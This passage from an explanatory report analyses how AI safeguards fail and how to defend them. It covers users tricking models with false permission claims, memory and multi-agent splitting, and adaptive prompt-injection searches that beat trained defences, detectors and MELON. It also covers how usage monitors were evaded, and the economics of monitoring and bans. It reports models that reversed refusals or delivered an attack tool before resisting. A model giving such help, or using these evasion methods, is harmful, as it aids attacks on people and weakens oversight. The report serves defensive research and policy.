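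Users most often claimed that they owned the equipment or were taking part in a security contest or an authorised search for bugs. Some saved these claims in the model's long-term memory so that they would apply to every later session. Others split a risky job across sessions and files. One group divided its operation among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the whole plan, and broke into several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Talos saw little or no resistance from the models in that case.

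Models sometimes objected. One user with little programming knowledge got a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model began to resist as the real purpose became clear, but by then it had delivered the basic tool, and the user appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Another model called a bulk-mail scheme "phishing-adjacent", then reversed its assessment when the user claimed the addresses belonged to former customers. In a third case, a model refused to look for weaknesses in an app, so the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work.

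These logs come from people careless enough to expose them, so more skilled attackers may use other methods. The logs also concern hacking, where legitimate testers and criminals often make the same requests, so we can learn little from them about safeguards on biological weapons. Still, they are strong evidence that many criminals don't need gradients. Making GCG more expensive does not protect a safeguard that accepts false claims of permission.

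### Defending open-weight models

With an open-weight model, the attacker can compute gradients directly and does not need to transfer an attack from another model. But even then, gradient attacks are rarely the easiest option. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. A public jailbreak written for the previous version still worked unchanged. According to Gleave, FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a frontier open-weight model. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for their leaderboard.

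Only defences built into a model's weights protect a copy on someone else's machine. An attacker can remove the model's refusals by training it further or suppressing the internal activity that produces them, so researchers have turned to limiting what the model knows.

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the text used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. If the model never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous, removing its refusals won't reveal the method. OpenAI filtered the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, and Gleave says several research groups have confirmed that the approach works. This affects how to interpret the attack success rates given earlier. The attacks in *Claudini* got a model from the gpt-oss family to comply with requests about weapons, but a model can agree to help and still lack the knowledge to give a correct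 answer.

An attacker who has the documents that filtering removed can train the model on them or put them in the prompt, although someone who can find and recognise the right documents needs the model less. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking. Gleave notes that writing malicious software that hides deep in an operating system is similar to writing an ordinary driver, so a developer can't remove the first skill without losing the second.

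Two newer approaches try to avoid these problems. One confines dangerous knowledge to a separate part of the network during training, so the developer can leave it out of the public version. The other, tamper-resistant training, aims to make refusals survive further training. Gleave is optimistic about both, but filtering has the stronger record so far. Developers have been slow to adopt changes to pretraining because it is the most expensive stage and they don't want to risk spoiling it. FAR.AI can test such changes on near-copies of Nvidia's smaller Nemotron model for about $100,000 a run, or on a 120-billion-parameter version for about $2 million.

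*Snare* (2026) describes another defence, TrapSuffix, which trains a model to disrupt gradient searches for suffixes. Attacks developed on the trained model were also less successful against closed models, by an average of 4.33%. However, an attacker can search on a different open model, and TrapSuffix does nothing against someone who retrains the model or uses an ordinary template.

### Products built on open-weight models

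Cheaper gradient attacks matter most for products that companies build on open-weight models. An attacker can download the same weights, search privately for a string that breaks the model, and then use it on the product. The company sees none of the failed attempts, and if it has not changed the weights, the attack doesn't have to transfer to a different model.

The main danger to these products is prompt injection. People who want harmful answers from an open-weight model have little reason to attack a company's version, because they can run their own copy. But to steal data from the company's customers, an attacker has to take over the agent those customers use. The attacker can't retrain the agent's model and may get only one chance to plant text, so a string tuned in advance is valuable. The agent-designed attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B show how well such strings can work, even against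 a model trained to resist them.

A company can make this harder by training its copy further and keeping the new weights private. *Snare* found almost no transfer in either direction between a base model and a copy trained with TrapSuffix. Ordinary further training may protect less. TrapSuffix is designed to disrupt such attacks, and the injections made on Qwen3-4B still worked on a much larger related model about a quarter to a third of the time. The company can also put classifiers around the model and monitor its use, which the original developer cannot do for it.

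## Which defences hold against attackers who adapt?

A company that puts classifiers and monitoring around a model will probably choose them based on their published test results. Many of those results come from static tests, in which researchers replay a fixed list of known attacks. A real attacker can change an attack that fails and try again.

### Why old attacks flatter a defence

An adaptive attacker needs only one input that works, and can search for it. Suppose each new wording of a request has a 1% chance of getting past a defence, independently of the others. A test with one wording per request reports an attack success rate of 1%. An attacker who tries 300 wordings succeeds with probability

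1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

even without learning anything from the failures. Developers widen the gap when they train a defence on the published attacks that they later use to test it.

In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack AI agents in 21 scenarios, reading each response before trying again. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first attempt and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would have a 14% chance of at least one success, so part of the rise may come from repeated attempts alone.

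Researchers working on images learned this lesson years earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, but inputs that fooled the model still existed. Athalye and colleagues worked around this and broke six completely and one partially. Designers then began to run their own adaptive tests, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more defences whose designers had run such tests, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). No single strategy would have beaten all 13. DiffPure's accuracy later fell under adaptive attack too.

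### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues brought this kind of testing to language models in October 2025, in a paper for the USENIX Security conference of 2026. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It chose twelve defences in four groups:

- Three add instructions to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text.
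- Three train the model on attacks.
- Four are detectors that screen text for attacks.
- Two rely on a secret, such as a hidden key that the model should still be able to repeat after reading suspicious text.

The team used four kinds of attacker and chose the ones it thought most likely to beat each defence. The first was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). The second was a language model that improved through reinforcement learning as it attacked. The third was an automated search in which a language model rewrote promising earlier attacks for up to 800 queries. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people competing in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

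Among the trained defences, Meta-SecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the ready-made injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The automated search raised that rate to 96%. The reinforcement-learning attacker beat the other two trained defences, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, in every case. For two of the prompting defences, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. The third, RPO, which is meant to stop jailbreaks, failed against 98% of attacks from the reinforcement-learning attacker and 96% from GCG.

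The search bypassed three of the detectors about 90% of the time or more, and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Data Sentinel, one of the two defences with a secret, was reported to miss almost no attacks, but the team bypassed it in every case. The other, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and checks whether the agent attempts the same actions. The search bypassed MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked and 95% of the time with that information.

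These results depend on the model behind the defence. The next table covers the defences that the team tested with both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini. Each success rate is the share of 80 scenarios in which the agent carried out the attacker's task.

| Defence | Ready-made attacks, Gemini | Search, Gemini | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
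| Spotlighting (prompting) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompting) | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (secret) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The ready-made attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A static test on that model would have given a perfect score to every defence in the table and to the undefended model, even though the search beat the undefended model three times in four. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, about half as many as without it and too few for most companies to sell such an agent.

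Adding a second defence did not reliably help. The search succeeded in 61% of scenarios with PIGuard in front of Llama-3.3 70B, and in 64% with PIGuard in front of Meta-SecAlign, a version of the same Llama model trained against injections. However, the median number of queries before a success rose from 45 to 93.

The contest and the search had 29 scenarios in common. Between them, the participants succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours people because many of them attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted every scenario, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

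### What the study leaves out about price

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large amount of computation to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. They published query counts for the search, but not how much money or computation it used. The median successful attack took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. These medians exclude scenarios where the search failed, and each round also needed a powerful language model to write the next attacks.

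The contest gives a better hint of how much effort an attack takes, because it recorded the share of individual submissions that worked. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. That is about nine submissions per success without MELON and 250 with it, so MELON made the attack far more laborious even though people broke it. But the effect was inconsistent. With GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, the success rate rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). Each comparison covers a single scenario, and the participants varied in skill and effort.

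Gradient-based attacks caused few of these failures. The team used GCG on only one of the twelve defences and recommended attacks that work directly on text, because it found gradient-based attacks on language models still unreliable. *Learning to Inject* (2026) similarly found that GCG raised the success rate of prompt injections on Qwen3-4B only from 11.2%, for a plainly worded instruction, to 23.0%. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning did far better. The gradient-based methods from *Claudini* have since beaten Meta-SecAlign, but only on a very simple task. A defender who worries only about cheaper gradient-based attacks would therefore miss the attacks that broke most of these defences.

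### Layered systems and defences in ordinary code

Nasr and colleagues tested some pairs of defences, but not most of the layered systems that large developers now use. Their attackers also did not risk losing an account.

Evidence on layered systems is thinner and mixed. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built an open-source pipeline with classifiers on both requests and answers, then attacked it, raising the attack success rate on clearly harmful requests from 0% to 71%. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported in 2026 that an automated attack had found universal jailbreaks for classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI, and advised developers to look for suspicious patterns across many requests. The attack needed hundreds of thousands of queries from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. On ordinary accounts, repeated flags would probably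 have ended it early.

People can get past such systems too. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

Some defences do not rely on a model's judgement. In plan-then-execute designs such as CaMeL, the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, so text planted in an email cannot add a new action. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out because their own attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. The designs suit only some jobs, though, because an agent cannot plan everything in advance when its actions depend on the contents of an email.

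*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reached a similar result in tests of whether an attacker could extract secrets. Its automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts on nine defence set-ups and eventually beat every one that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Protecting a secret is easier than blocking help with weapons, because a developer who knows the secret can write code to look for it but cannot list every dangerous answer in advance.

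### How to run a convincing adaptive test

Adaptive attacks can vary widely in strength. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) applied Meta-SecAlign's training to Qwen3.6-27B and tested the resulting model against three attacks. Fixed templates succeeded on 28.9% of examples, a basic adaptive attack on 5.5%, and PISmith, which trains a new attacking model against each target, on 94.0%. Testing with only the basic adaptive attack would have made the model look safer than testing with the fixed templates.

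Nasr and colleagues recommend that designers try hard to break their own defence, tell human testers how it works, and make it easy for outsiders to attack. They also warn against designing a defence to beat only the particular attacks in their paper. Using several attackers helps, since different attackers find different weaknesses. Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacking models and got up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best model found alone.

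The scoring needs checking as well. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model learned to earn a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which exploited the scoring without testing the defence. Scoring errors can also make a defence look worse than it is. A common benchmark counts an injection as successful if a particular word appears in the answer, so "indicate" counts as containing "cat". *SecPO* reports 67 false successes of this kind among 1,024 answers checked by hand.

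### Trained defences that have survived so far

Two of Meta-SecAlign's designers have accepted that adaptive attacks beat it more than 95% of the time. Their October 2026 paper with three colleagues, *SecPO*, attributes this to the original training, which used only weak, fixed injections and pulled the model back towards its undefended version.

Their new method starts with pairs of answers to the same attacked text. The good answer does the user's task and the bad one follows the injection. Training minimises

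loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(good | attacked) / π₀(good | clean) ) − log( π(bad | attacked) / π₀(bad | clean) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to it, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. "Clean" means the same text without the injection. In the older training, the original model also read the attacked text.

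This small change matters because the original model is easy to fool. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the original model gives the bad one 90% of the time on the attacked text and 1% of the time on the clean text. Halfway through training, the new model gives the bad answer 50% of the time on the attacked text. The expression in square brackets is then already 2.2 under the old formula, so the training updates shrink, but it is −4.6 under the new formula, so they stay large.

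The designers also attacked the model throughout its training. For each of 19,157 examples, a language model proposed up to 240 injections, and the trainer used the best one. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the run took 18 hours on 16 H200 graphics processors and also required paid calls to two Gemini models. *SecPO* estimates that the fastest gradient-based attacks take about a minute of graphics processor time per example. At that rate, the attacks alone would take about 320 processor hours for one pass through the data, compared with 288 for the whole run. A further fall in the compute needed for gradient-based attacks could make them a practical alternative for training.

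The designers then reused the finished injections to train Qwen3.6-27B in seven hours on eight processors. They attacked the trained model with the search method from Nasr and colleagues, allowing 800 attempts per scenario. The search succeeded in 8.8% of scenarios, compared with 78.8% for the same model with Meta-SecAlign's training and 81.3% with no defence. The model completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did before training.

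This is the best result so far for a trained defence against a strong adaptive attack, but it rests on 80 scenarios, of which seven failed. Sitawarin, who ran the search attacks for Nasr and colleagues, also co-wrote *SecPO*, so the team knew the attack well, but no one outside the team has yet reported trying to break the model. The main tests also assumed that the attacker lacks the weights, which the team has released. *SecPO* argues that a filter can easily catch the unreadable strings that gradient attacks produce, and reports better resistance to one such attack, GCG, in a separate test. The newer gradient methods that beat Meta-SecAlign would be a harder test.

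Peng and colleagues, from the same group at Berkeley, instead score each token of the model's answer by how likely the original model would have been to write it without the injection. When the model does the user's task and then also follows the injection, training can discourage only the part that follows the injection. PISmith succeeded on 9.0% of examples against a model trained this way, compared with 94.0% against one trained with Meta-SecAlign's method. AgentDojo's ready-made attacks had similar success rates against the two models, at 4.7% and 5.5%.

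A third trained defence, from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), has lower attack success rates, but the evidence for it is weaker. With the defence in place, six adaptive attacks succeeded on average 2.9% of the time against a small Qwen model and 3.8% against a small Llama model. But the same attacks succeeded only about 32% and 14% of the time with no defence, and 12.5% and 5.0% against Meta-SecAlign, which stronger attacks have beaten easily.

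All three defences address prompt injection. There the designer can define the right behaviour exactly, because the model should answer as it would if the planted text were not there. A jailbreak prompt has no clean version whose answer the model could copy, because the harmful request comes from the user. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well training can stop jailbreaks.

### The evidence for each of the four defences

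Adversarial training has been tested the most openly, because anyone can download many of the trained models and attack them, and independent researchers have done so. The older methods failed badly, and independent researchers have not yet tested the promising new ones.

Input purification has been tested on images for years, mostly with discouraging results. For text, most of the evidence comes from each method's designers. Nasr and colleagues did not test paraphrasing or voting over altered copies, so their results do not show whether those defences hold.

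The classifiers tested in public research differ from those used in products. The detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke were mostly small public models, while paid testers have spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers. This testing is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, but outsiders cannot repeat it without Anthropic's cooperation, and UK AISI has since shown that automated attacks can succeed where most of those testers failed.

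Usage monitoring has the fewest public tests. The closest research is on systems that protect image classifiers by looking for runs of similar queries. The first of these banned accounts, so an attacker could defeat it by opening more accounts. A later one, Blacklight, compared queries from all users and refused any that were too similar. Its designers calculated that an attacker who waited for its daily reset would need about three years to complete an attack. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, then adapted their attacks to four such systems, including Blacklight, and raised the success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. This worked because each refusal or ban revealed something about which queries the system treated as similar.

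Even an imperfect monitor can make an attack more expensive. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) cites a system that forced attackers to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. How much that deters attackers depends on the price of an account. Such systems also inconvenience ordinary users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that harmless images that resemble one another, such as stills from a security camera, can trigger false alarms.

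Monitors for language models judge what a conversation is about, and a ban may come days after the request that caused it. Attackers therefore get less feedback to adapt to than they did from Blacklight's instant refusals. This is a reason to expect such monitors to hold up better, but not a test result. The trial Greenblatt proposed, with experts posing as attackers, would directly measure how well they hold up.

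## When detection can replace prevention

Monitoring mostly catches attackers after the model has answered, so a provider that relies on it instead of prevention accepts that some attacks will succeed. That can be reasonable if each detection is a large enough setback for the attacker and if people can repair most of the damage from the attacks that get through.

### Attack cost with and without monitoring

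A simple calculation shows how training and monitoring each change the attack cost. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that each attempt costs the attacker c and succeeds with probability p. The provider detects each attempt with probability d, and every detection costs the attacker an account worth a. An attacker needs 1/p attempts for one success on average, so without monitoring a success costs

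c / p

With monitoring, each attempt also brings an expected loss of d · a, and a success costs

(c + d · a) / p

Suppose p is 0.001, d is 1% and a is $20. The attacker then makes an average of 1,000 attempts and loses ten accounts, worth $200, per success. The table shows the average cost of a success as attempts become cheaper, with and without extra training that cuts p to 0.0001.

| Cost of one attempt | Neither | Extra training only | Monitoring only | Both |
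|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $1,200 | $12,000 |
| $0.10 | $100 | $1,000 | $300 | $3,000 |
| $0.01 | $10 | $100 | $210 | $2,100 |

Monitoring sets a floor of $200 on the cost of an attack, even if attempts are free. Training multiplies the attack cost by ten at any price per attempt, but without monitoring that cost still falls in proportion to the price of computation. Training alone protects much better than monitoring alone at $1 per attempt but worse at one cent, and the two are equal at about 2.2 cents. Adding training to monitoring raises the floor to $2,000, because an attacker who needs ten times as many attempts loses ten times as many accounts.

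Better detection becomes more valuable as attempts get cheaper. If the provider doubles d to 2%, a success costs $200 more, whatever the price of computation. That is an increase of 17% when attempts cost $1 and 95% when they cost one cent.

FAR.AI's prices for universal jailbreaks leave out the cost of banned accounts, so they correspond to the first formula. A real attacker on a monitored service would pay more, but nobody has published how much more.

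### Which attackers a ban deters

An attacker who would gain V from a success has a reason to continue only while V is greater than the attack cost. Monitoring therefore deters the attacker when

d > (p · V − c) / a

If each attempt costs one cent and the other numbers stay the same, a detection rate above 0.7% deters someone who would gain $150. Someone who would gain $10,000 gives up only if the provider catches about half of all attempts. No detection rate deters an attacker who would gain more than $20,010. Even if the provider caught every attempt, that attacker could open 1,000 accounts, use each one once and still expect a success. To deter this attacker, the provider has to make accounts harder to replace or successes rarer.

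In this calculation, monitoring reduces the attacker's profit but prevents no attacks until it passes the threshold, where attacks stop altogether. Real attackers differ in what they want and can only guess at p and d, so deterrence would grow more gradually. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who chooses whether to attack to the Gordon-Loeb model, a standard way to choose a security budget in which the chance of a breach depends on the defender's spending. This more detailed analysis finds that the defender should generally spend substantially more than in the original model, and that the best amount jumps in a similar way at certain levels of initial vulnerability.

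### Private searches, cheap accounts and shared jailbreaks

The $200 floor exists because the provider can see all 1,000 attempts. An attacker who searches on a private copy of an open-weight model exposes only the finished attacks. If each search costs s and a share t of the results transfer to the target, a success costs

(s + c + d · a) / t

In the earlier example of a $1 GCG search with a 1.3% transfer rate to Claude Sonnet 4, monitoring adds only about $15 to the attacker's cost. Against a product built on the same open-weight model, where the transfer rate might be 50%, it adds 40 cents. But unreadable strings may be easier to notice than ordinary requests. If the monitor caught half of them, it would add about $770 in the first case and $20 in the second. Monitoring adds nothing for someone who runs the model privately, since, as *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents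 to Hack* (2026) notes, releasing the weights removes the developer's control over use.

The value of an account matters as much as the detection rate. If a new account costs $1 instead of $20, the floor falls from $200 to $10. Stolen and resold accounts can lower it further. Identity checks raise it, because a person who has shown a passport risks arrest as well as the price of the account. That risk does little to deter a hacker whose own government is paying for the operation.

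The floor also depends on how quickly the provider acts. With a 1% detection rate, an account lasts an average of 100 attempts if the ban is immediate. If the attacker makes 900 more attempts while a reviewer works through the queue, each account lasts 1,000 attempts and the floor drops to $20. Pausing suspicious accounts automatically, as Greenblatt proposes, would restore the original floor.

Sharing jailbreaks weakens both robustness training and monitoring. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a universal jailbreak from the time of ChatGPT's launch that users could add to almost any request. The first person to find such a jailbreak pays for the whole search, and later users pay almost nothing. FAR.AI estimates from its tests that a universal jailbreak for the strongest models costs at least $14,200. If 1,000 people use one that cost $14,200 to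 find, the average cost is $14.20 per person.

Later users also succeed much more often, so they lose few accounts. Suppose the shared jailbreak works on 75% of requests, each request costs one cent and the provider still detects 1% of them. An answer then costs 28 cents, of which 27 cents is the expected loss of accounts. The earlier $200 floor applied to someone who was still searching for a jailbreak.

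Wide sharing gives the provider more chances to discover the jailbreak. At a 1% detection rate, the first detection comes after 100 uses on average, which takes two days if people use the jailbreak 50 times a day. A repair that takes two weeks, as Anthropic's did for Claude Fable 5, leaves time for another 700 uses. A total of 800 uses may be good enough when each one produces a fraudulent email, but it is a poor result when each one produces a usable part of a weapons recipe.

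### A weapons recipe and an intrusion campaign

A weapons project might need ten answers, while a hacking campaign might take 1,000 steps. If the provider has a 1% chance of detecting each answer or step, and bans the account as soon as it detects one, it will catch the weapons team before the tenth answer only about 9% of the time. It will stop the hackers after 100 steps on average, preventing about 90% of the harm if every step does the same amount.

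Real intrusions do not spread their harm so evenly. Hackers may steal the most valuable files early, or spend weeks preparing and do all the damage on the last day. But victims can usually still respond to a warning by changing passwords, closing the hole the hackers used and restoring files from backups. Anthropic's warnings during the 2025 espionage campaign were useful for this reason.

After a provider bans a weapons team, the team still has the information it has already read. Detection may still be valuable, because the team has to obtain materials and equipment before it can hurt anyone. If the provider knows the user's name and contacts the police quickly, the police may have time to intervene. The provider then depends on institutions it does not control. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI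 developers, calls for measures across society to complement technical safeguards. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders, whether or not the customer used an AI model.

Some cyberattacks are as hard to undo as a weapons attack. Tampering with a hospital's equipment or a city's water supply can kill people within minutes. It is therefore more useful to distinguish attacks by how much harm can still be prevented once the provider notices them. Subject labels such as "cyber" and "biology" are only a rough guide to that.

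Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 partly reflect this distinction. The classifiers are supposed to block all requests for physical sabotage, data-wiping software and other uses that help attackers much more than defenders, but allow debugging and analyzing system logs. For low-risk activities that could help either side, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, the company expects to allow many requests and block the rest as part of its safety margin. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes the possible responses as allowing, monitoring or blocking a request.

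Security professionals do work such as writing exploits and breaking into networks every day, with their clients' permission. Anthropic expects to block this work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. The company would then relax prevention because it knew more about its users. That knowledge would also make later detection more useful, because a known professional caught misusing the model could lose their reputation and livelihood.

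### When waiting for attacks is sound policy

Economists and computer scientists studied the choice between prevention and response long before language models became common. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009), Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues asked when a defender who learns from attacks can do as well as one who plans ahead with full knowledge of the system.

They represent a computer network as a map of steps that an attacker can take, such as breaking into a web server and then moving to the database behind it. Some places on the map are worth money to the attacker. The defender divides a fixed budget among the steps, and more spending on a step makes it more expensive to use. An attacker's return is

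return on attack = reward / cost

The defender tries to push the attacker's return so low that the attacker gives up. In one example, the defender does best by splitting the budget equally between the web server and the database, which limits the return to 1. Spending everything on the web server raises the return to 5, and spending everything on the database lets the attacker take over the web server at no cost.

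The reactive defender starts without any map and learns about a step only when an attacker uses it. After each attack, the defender moves some money towards the steps the attacker used. The share of the budget that goes to a step is proportional to

β^(−k / w)

where k is the number of attacks that have used the step, w measures how hard it is to defend, and β is a number between 0 and 1. A lower β produces a stronger reaction. If β is 0.8 and w is 1, and attackers have used one step three times and another once, the first gets 61% of the budget and the second gets 39%. This gradual shift avoids the common mistake of spending everything on the latest attack.

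Barth and colleagues proved that the attacker's average profit against this defender approaches the average profit against the best fixed plan. For a map of E steps that are equally easy to defend (w = 1), the difference after T attacks is at most

B · √(ln E / 2T) + B · (ln E + 1) / T

where B is the defender's budget. With 100 steps, the difference is at most 5% of the budget after 1,000 attacks and 21% after 100. After ten attacks, the formula gives slightly more than the whole budget, which is no guarantee at all, since the entire budget could not raise the cost of an attack by more than that. The defender has to survive many attacks for the result to mean much.

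A reactive defender can even do better than a planner who misjudges what attackers want. Suppose there are ten equally exposed targets, and only one is worth anything to the attacker. A planner who doesn't know which target that is has to divide the budget equally among all ten, and the attacker's return is ten times what it would be against a fully informed planner. The reactive defender learns from the first attacks which target to spend the budget on.

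The result depends on the assumptions that no single attack is catastrophic, that the defender can move money freely, and that the defender can see the attacks. Barth and colleagues accept that learning from attacks works poorly against catastrophic ones, because there may be no next round in which to use the lesson. For other attacks, they advise companies to buy monitoring tools and to test and release fixes faster.

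An AI provider meets these conditions only in part. It can retrain a classifier within weeks, but it can't filter the pretraining data of a finished model without training a new one. It also detects only some attacks. If it detects one in 100, it needs roughly 100 times as many attacks to learn as much as the defender in the theorem. Waiting is easiest to justify for frequent, minor misuse such as fraud, because the provider has plenty of cases to learn from and can recover from each mistake.

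Another line of work assumes that the defender can only estimate what each attack would cost. In the Iterated Weakest Link model, the defender chooses which of a system's weaknesses to protect in each round. The attacker knows the exact costs and uses the cheapest attack still open. British banks faced this kind of attacker when they added chips to payment cards. Criminals took cloned cards to foreign cash machines that did not check the chip, and fraud without a physical card rose much more than the banks had forecast.

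Waiting for attacks can cost less than preventing them when a defender doesn't know which weaknesses attackers will exploit. Suppose a system has four weaknesses, each costs $30 to fix, and each successful attack does $20 of damage. Attackers will exploit two of the weaknesses, one after the other, and will find the remaining two too expensive. A defender who knew which two would pay $60 to fix them in advance. One who doesn't know can fix all four for $120, or wait for both attacks and pay $100 in damage and repairs. Waiting would cost $160, more than fixing all four, if each attack did $50 of damage, or if the damage stayed at $20 but a late repair cost twice as much as an early one.

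*The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends this model to work done before a product's release. Careful engineering at that stage reduces the defender's uncertainty about weaknesses and raises the attacker's costs. In the example, a $20 test that identified the two weaknesses would reduce the total to $80, less than the cost of either fixing everything or waiting. Paying outsiders to attack an AI model before its release serves the same purpose if they try the attacks that criminals would later choose.

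All of this work treats security as a contest with an attacker who responds to the defence. Barth and colleagues credit Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue (2008) with stressing that this response matters for investment decisions. It also affects the value of detection. A provider that counts only the attackers it catches will miss those its monitoring deterred, and may conclude that a successful monitor is useless.

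Some deterred attackers will attack another company instead, as Barth and colleagues expect. The cheapest universal jailbreak in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* costs $58, so a provider that raises the minimum cost of jailbreaking its own model to $200 may mainly send attackers to a competitor. The provider still protects its own users from prompt injection, because an attacker who wants their data can't get it from a different company's agent. But the public is no safer if an attacker who wants help with a weapon gets the same help from another model.

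### Advice on combining safeguards

GovAI's August 2026 survey groups safeguards by where they act. Filtering pretraining data and later safety training change the model itself, while monitoring and access control apply during use. Evaluations before release help the developer decide how to release the model and which safeguards to add, and continue to inform improvements afterwards. In the cost calculation, safety training lowers p, monitoring raises d and access control raises a, so a provider may still be protected if one of them is weak. Filtering mainly reduces what the attacker gains from a successful attack.

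GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers make such a combination easier to judge by reporting how easily people can get past their safeguards, how capable the model is when they do, and how often the safeguards block harmless requests. Developers should report this separately for each major version of a service, since the same model may have different protections on different platforms. The required protection should also increase as models become more useful for biological work.

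GovAI supports special access for vetted researchers and says that a developer who relaxes a model's restrictions for them should add oversight to compensate. This exchanges prevention for detection more narrowly than opening a dangerous model to the public and hoping to catch the people who misuse it. Vetting reduces the number of attackers among the users.

GovAI also sketches combined "safeguard levels" that would rate a whole deployment against different kinds of attacker. This is better than asking whether a model is safe in general, because the $210 attack cost of the hypothetical service above would deter a casual attacker but hardly slow down a well-funded group. A useful rating would need evidence about access control and monitoring, which GovAI says most current evaluations do not cover.

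Evidence is thin for all kinds of safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harm in all contexts, and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about safeguards and monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the measures its members use or study, and their known limitations, but says the field is at an early stage. Outsiders therefore can't estimate p, d and a for a real service, and probably not every provider could do so for its own.

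Severity scales address a smaller problem, which is how urgently to respond to a particular jailbreak. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity, from July 2026, has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers add up scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
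- How many different attacks does it help with?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find or obtain it?

The first criterion is capability gain, and a jailbreak that provides none is graded CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be graded CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak can therefore become less severe even if no one fixes it, because other tools gain the same capability.

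The scale also scores availability. A jailbreak that is already public gets the highest score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets zero. Reviewers may never lower the final level, but they may raise it if the developer can't repair the problem soon or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other known weaknesses.

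In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a scale of its own. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, with grades based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Those criteria closely match the first three questions in Anthropic's draft. A common scale would let companies and governments agree on which reports need a same-day response. It might also have shortened June's argument over whether the Fable 5 bypass justified shutting the model down.

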